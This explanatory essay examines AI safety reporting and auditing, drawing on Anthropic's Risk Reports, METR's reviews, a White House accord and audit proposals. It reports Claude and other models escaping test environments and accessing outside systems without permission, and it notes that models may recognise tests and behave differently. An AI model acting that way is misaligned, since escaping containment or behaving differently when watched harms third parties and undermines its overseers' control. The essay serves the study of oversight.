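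The Risk Report of August 2026 also seems to contain a lot of new material. TheZvi, a blogger who was at first sceptical of these reports, judged in *Anthropic Risk Report* that almost all of the 186 pages were meaningfully new. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report disclosed that Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to known chemical and biological weapons, and had revised its earlier assessment of that risk. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". A company that only wanted to look safe would have had little reason to publish either fact.

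But documentation can grow while the evidence behind it weakens. According to the same summary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research had saturated, meaning that models now score so close to the maximum that the tests can hardly distinguish one model from a more capable successor. Developers can keep running such tests and reporting the results at length. Anthropic kept its rating of this risk at "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

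A shorter card is no improvement if the developer has left things out. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and a governance expert called the card "meager". Anthropic was open about its blackmail test and drew alarmed headlines and criticism, which Today Headline warns could lead other companies to disclose less. If readers punish developers more for bad results than for missing ones, developers have a reason to run fewer tests or to publish only the reassuring results.

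A developer could make long cards much easier to judge by marking which tests are new, which results changed since the last model and which results affected the decision to release the new one. A reader could then find the evidence without comparing two documents of more than 200 pages each.

### An argument in eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) works much like a safety case. Its chapter on misalignment bases its argument on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the company would probably limit the harm from kinds of misalignment it already knows about, and that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

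Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and its assessment of how those models behave. Each claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how the claims combine.

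Four weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is safe, and each piece of evidence triples the odds. Four independent pieces raise them to 81 to 1. But if all four rely on the assumption that models behave the same way in tests as elsewhere, they can fail together, and the true odds could be closer to 3 to 1. One limitation Anthropic lists for its case is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

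The chapter also includes Claude's review of the argument. An AI reviewer may well find gaps in the reasoning, but its verdict is weak evidence about whether Claude can be trusted, since that is the question under review.

Outside reviewers have read these arguments closely, which QinetiQ failed to do with the Nimrod reports. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on AI automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low.

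Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants and answer options that were too coarse, and noted that other research had found such answers poorly calibrated. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It objected that the argument considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it automated all research.

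METR still accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do this kind of research. It expected Anthropic to change the report in response to its criticisms, and published reviews of both the original and the planned revision. In the updated review, METR noted that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not made public, and that it had not assessed whether withholding this evidence was appropriate.

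### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, evaluate their models and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets similar duties. Complying with these laws mostly produces documents that developers write about themselves. The European Commission can also make a substantive check by evaluating a model directly.

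A law that punishes a company for breaking its own published framework also gives it a reason to promise little. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms TheZvi lists, complains that Anthropic supplemented its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which he says has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. If so, an official checking Anthropic's internal use against the framework would find no violations. However, Anthropic's Risk Report does analyse the harm that internal use could cause.

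### Four layers of control

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, before the signing, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had got out of their test environments.

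The accord sets out four layers of controls and audits.

| Layer | Who does the work | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The developer's staff | The models, during training and deployment |
| Internal checks | A separate team in the company | Whether the controls work and staff fix the problems they find |
| External audit | An outside auditor or evaluator | Whether the controls, monitoring and detection work |
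| Board oversight | A committee of independent directors | Reports from the control staff and from both kinds of auditor |

Only the internal controls have to involve examining the models themselves. Suppose a developer's tests miss a dangerous ability. The internal team can truthfully report that staff ran every test and followed up every failure, and the external auditor can confirm this. The directors then receive two favourable reports about a model that only the developer's own testers have examined.

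The external audit could still become a substantive check, because under the accord it covers whether the controls work, which an auditor can test. For example, she could put an AI agent in a test environment with instructions to reach the internet, then see whether the barriers hold and how quickly anyone responds. She could also give a model a known dangerous ability and ask the developer's staff to evaluate it without telling them what she changed. But reading the procedures and interviewing the people who wrote them would also satisfy the accord.

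The accord does not rule out the weaker audit. The National Law Review points out that it sets no testing methods, auditor qualifications or standard of independence. The companies don't have to publish the results, and no federal agency supervises them. The agreement has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". In the accord's favour, the National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective, independently tested controls may stay useful for longer than detailed rules about how to build a model. The signatories also accepted that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense.

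Officials met the companies on 3 December to agree deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

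The companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before they settle the standards the auditors will apply. This could work well if the auditors help write demanding standards, but a company that chooses its auditor first can also choose one likely to accept the standards it wants. The December statement describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety". If the companies take those words literally, outsiders will examine models as well as controls.

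### Graded audits

If a report says only "audited", its readers can't tell how much the auditor verified, just as a tenant can't tell from a "pass" on a fire inspection what the inspector checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that would show readers how much an auditor had taken on trust.

At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company tells her, and her conclusions are mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, she assumes less and examines the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. At level 4, she can rule out significant deception by the company.

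Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors more confidential information and make them less reliant on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally possible. By their account, no auditor today could rule out being seriously misled by a frontier developer.

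The proposal addresses several problems that other industries have had with audits. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming that a company had met the ones it chose for itself. They would disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would list the conditions under which each finding held, and the finding would expire when those conditions changed, such as when the company updated the model. A non-profit body with government backing would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

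Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could still become a "checkbox exercise". The levels might contribute to this. If customers or insurers ask for level 2, companies will look for the cheapest auditor who can award it, as some software companies seem to have done with SOC 2 reports. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for such work. That doesn't weaken the case for stating how much an auditor could see, which takes very little effort.

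### Licensed verifiers and credit ratings

Another proposal would create a market of licensed auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, has argued for independent verification organisations, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out a similar idea in 2023. A government would choose the outcomes it wanted and license private organisations to verify them. Developers could volunteer for certification, and those certified would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to secure the outcomes could lose its licence.

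The attraction is that verifiers would compete to find better tests, while officials who lack technical skills would only have to define what counts as safe. The policy analyst Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects verifiers to compete on speed and price instead. He compares them with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank could go to another agency if one hesitated to give the top rating. The agencies had government certification too. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

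Scholl thinks the pressure could be worse in AI. Someone who buys a building wants the fire inspector to be strict, because the buyer would suffer in a fire. A company that buys AI may prefer a lenient verifier, since strangers would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe. He also criticises Fathom's version for leaving out Hadfield and Clark's idea that a verifier could impose real penalties without giving up income. A verifier that can only punish a client by withdrawing its certificate loses that client's business when it does so.

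Randomly assigning verifiers would stop developers from choosing lenient ones, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this isn't entirely true. Its auditors couldn't choose their clients but earned more if their readings were accurate, so they still had a reason to do better work. It would be hard to give AI verifiers the same incentive, because when two of them disagree about the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, no second measurement can show which one was more accurate and should be paid more.

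The method would work for narrower questions. A back-checker could repeat a verifier's test of whether a model refuses to help with a known weapon, or whether the company's defenses against theft stop a simulated attack. A government could pay for accuracy on those questions and assign verifiers at random for the rest. Even then, a verifier would depend on a few frontier developers for nearly all its work, and would probably feel some pressure to please them.

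### A desk inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. In an essay of 12 September 2026, he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and argued that embedded evaluators could verify whether it did. Evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported giving independent evaluators access like an employee's.

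Chiodo called Amodei's view of what this would require "extremely naive". He told Krywko that an auditor who receives a million documents can do no more than one who receives none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every kind of job in the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understands. Embedded evaluators would at least meet the right people, a large advantage over a reviewer who reads a finished report.

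Auditors who work inside an AI company might become too friendly with its staff. Chiodo expects auditors who get a badge, a desk and invitations to Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A company could reduce this danger by letting the auditors' employer rotate them, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works. A second team outside the building could also review the auditors' conclusions.

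The critics' other objection is that Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information before publication. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already lost "in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. The rule against removing unfavourable findings may be hard to enforce, because the evidence for such a finding can also be a trade secret.

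### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

METR had already begun an investigation of this kind, which Anthropic says was separate from the embedding plan. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build a better one sooner, the company has less and less time to check that each is safe.

Anthropic had set itself a threshold: AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. In the public version of its August Risk Report, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

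*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version. The company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall factor might plausibly have exceeded two. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

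METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by KSL. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement's uncertainty, so Anthropic's public statement wasn't clearly false. But it left out the company's own doubt about which side of the threshold it was on. Someone with only the public report could not have discovered that doubt.

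METR made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

Part of the evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the factor could be from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

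METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. In informal polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for a training run, and many of the extra experiments may yield nothing.

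To reach these conclusions, METR examined internal benchmark scores, training records, staff surveys and Anthropic's spending on AI agents. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that it also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic declined to provide a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it depended on the company's records of how they performed. It was still checking the substance of Anthropic's claim about its research, and it found a problem with how the company had reported it.

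### What the public could not read

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider can't tell how much Anthropic removed for each,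 because publishing the same page could both help a competitor and endanger the public.

The number of redactions is also a poor guide to how open a company has been, because reviewers who have seen little confidential evidence leave the company little to remove. Two weeks earlier, METR had published a different review, of the Risk Report's chapter on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. They had worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight.

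The subject of an audit also matters. Evidence about whether agents could escape control may be easier to publish than evidence about how to train a better model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report says otherwise, none of the four companies redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

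METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, so it has less reason to please a developer than an auditor who needs the fee. But it depends on companies for access, and they also let it use their models for free, both for evaluations and for its own research. A company that disliked a report could refuse to cooperate next time. METR published its criticism of Anthropic anyway, which is some evidence of its independence.

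Another team could check METR's work without publishing confidential information. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give full reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary. TheZvi wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report. If Congress also obtained the underlying data, it could ask a second team to repeat the calculations and judge whether the public version was fair.
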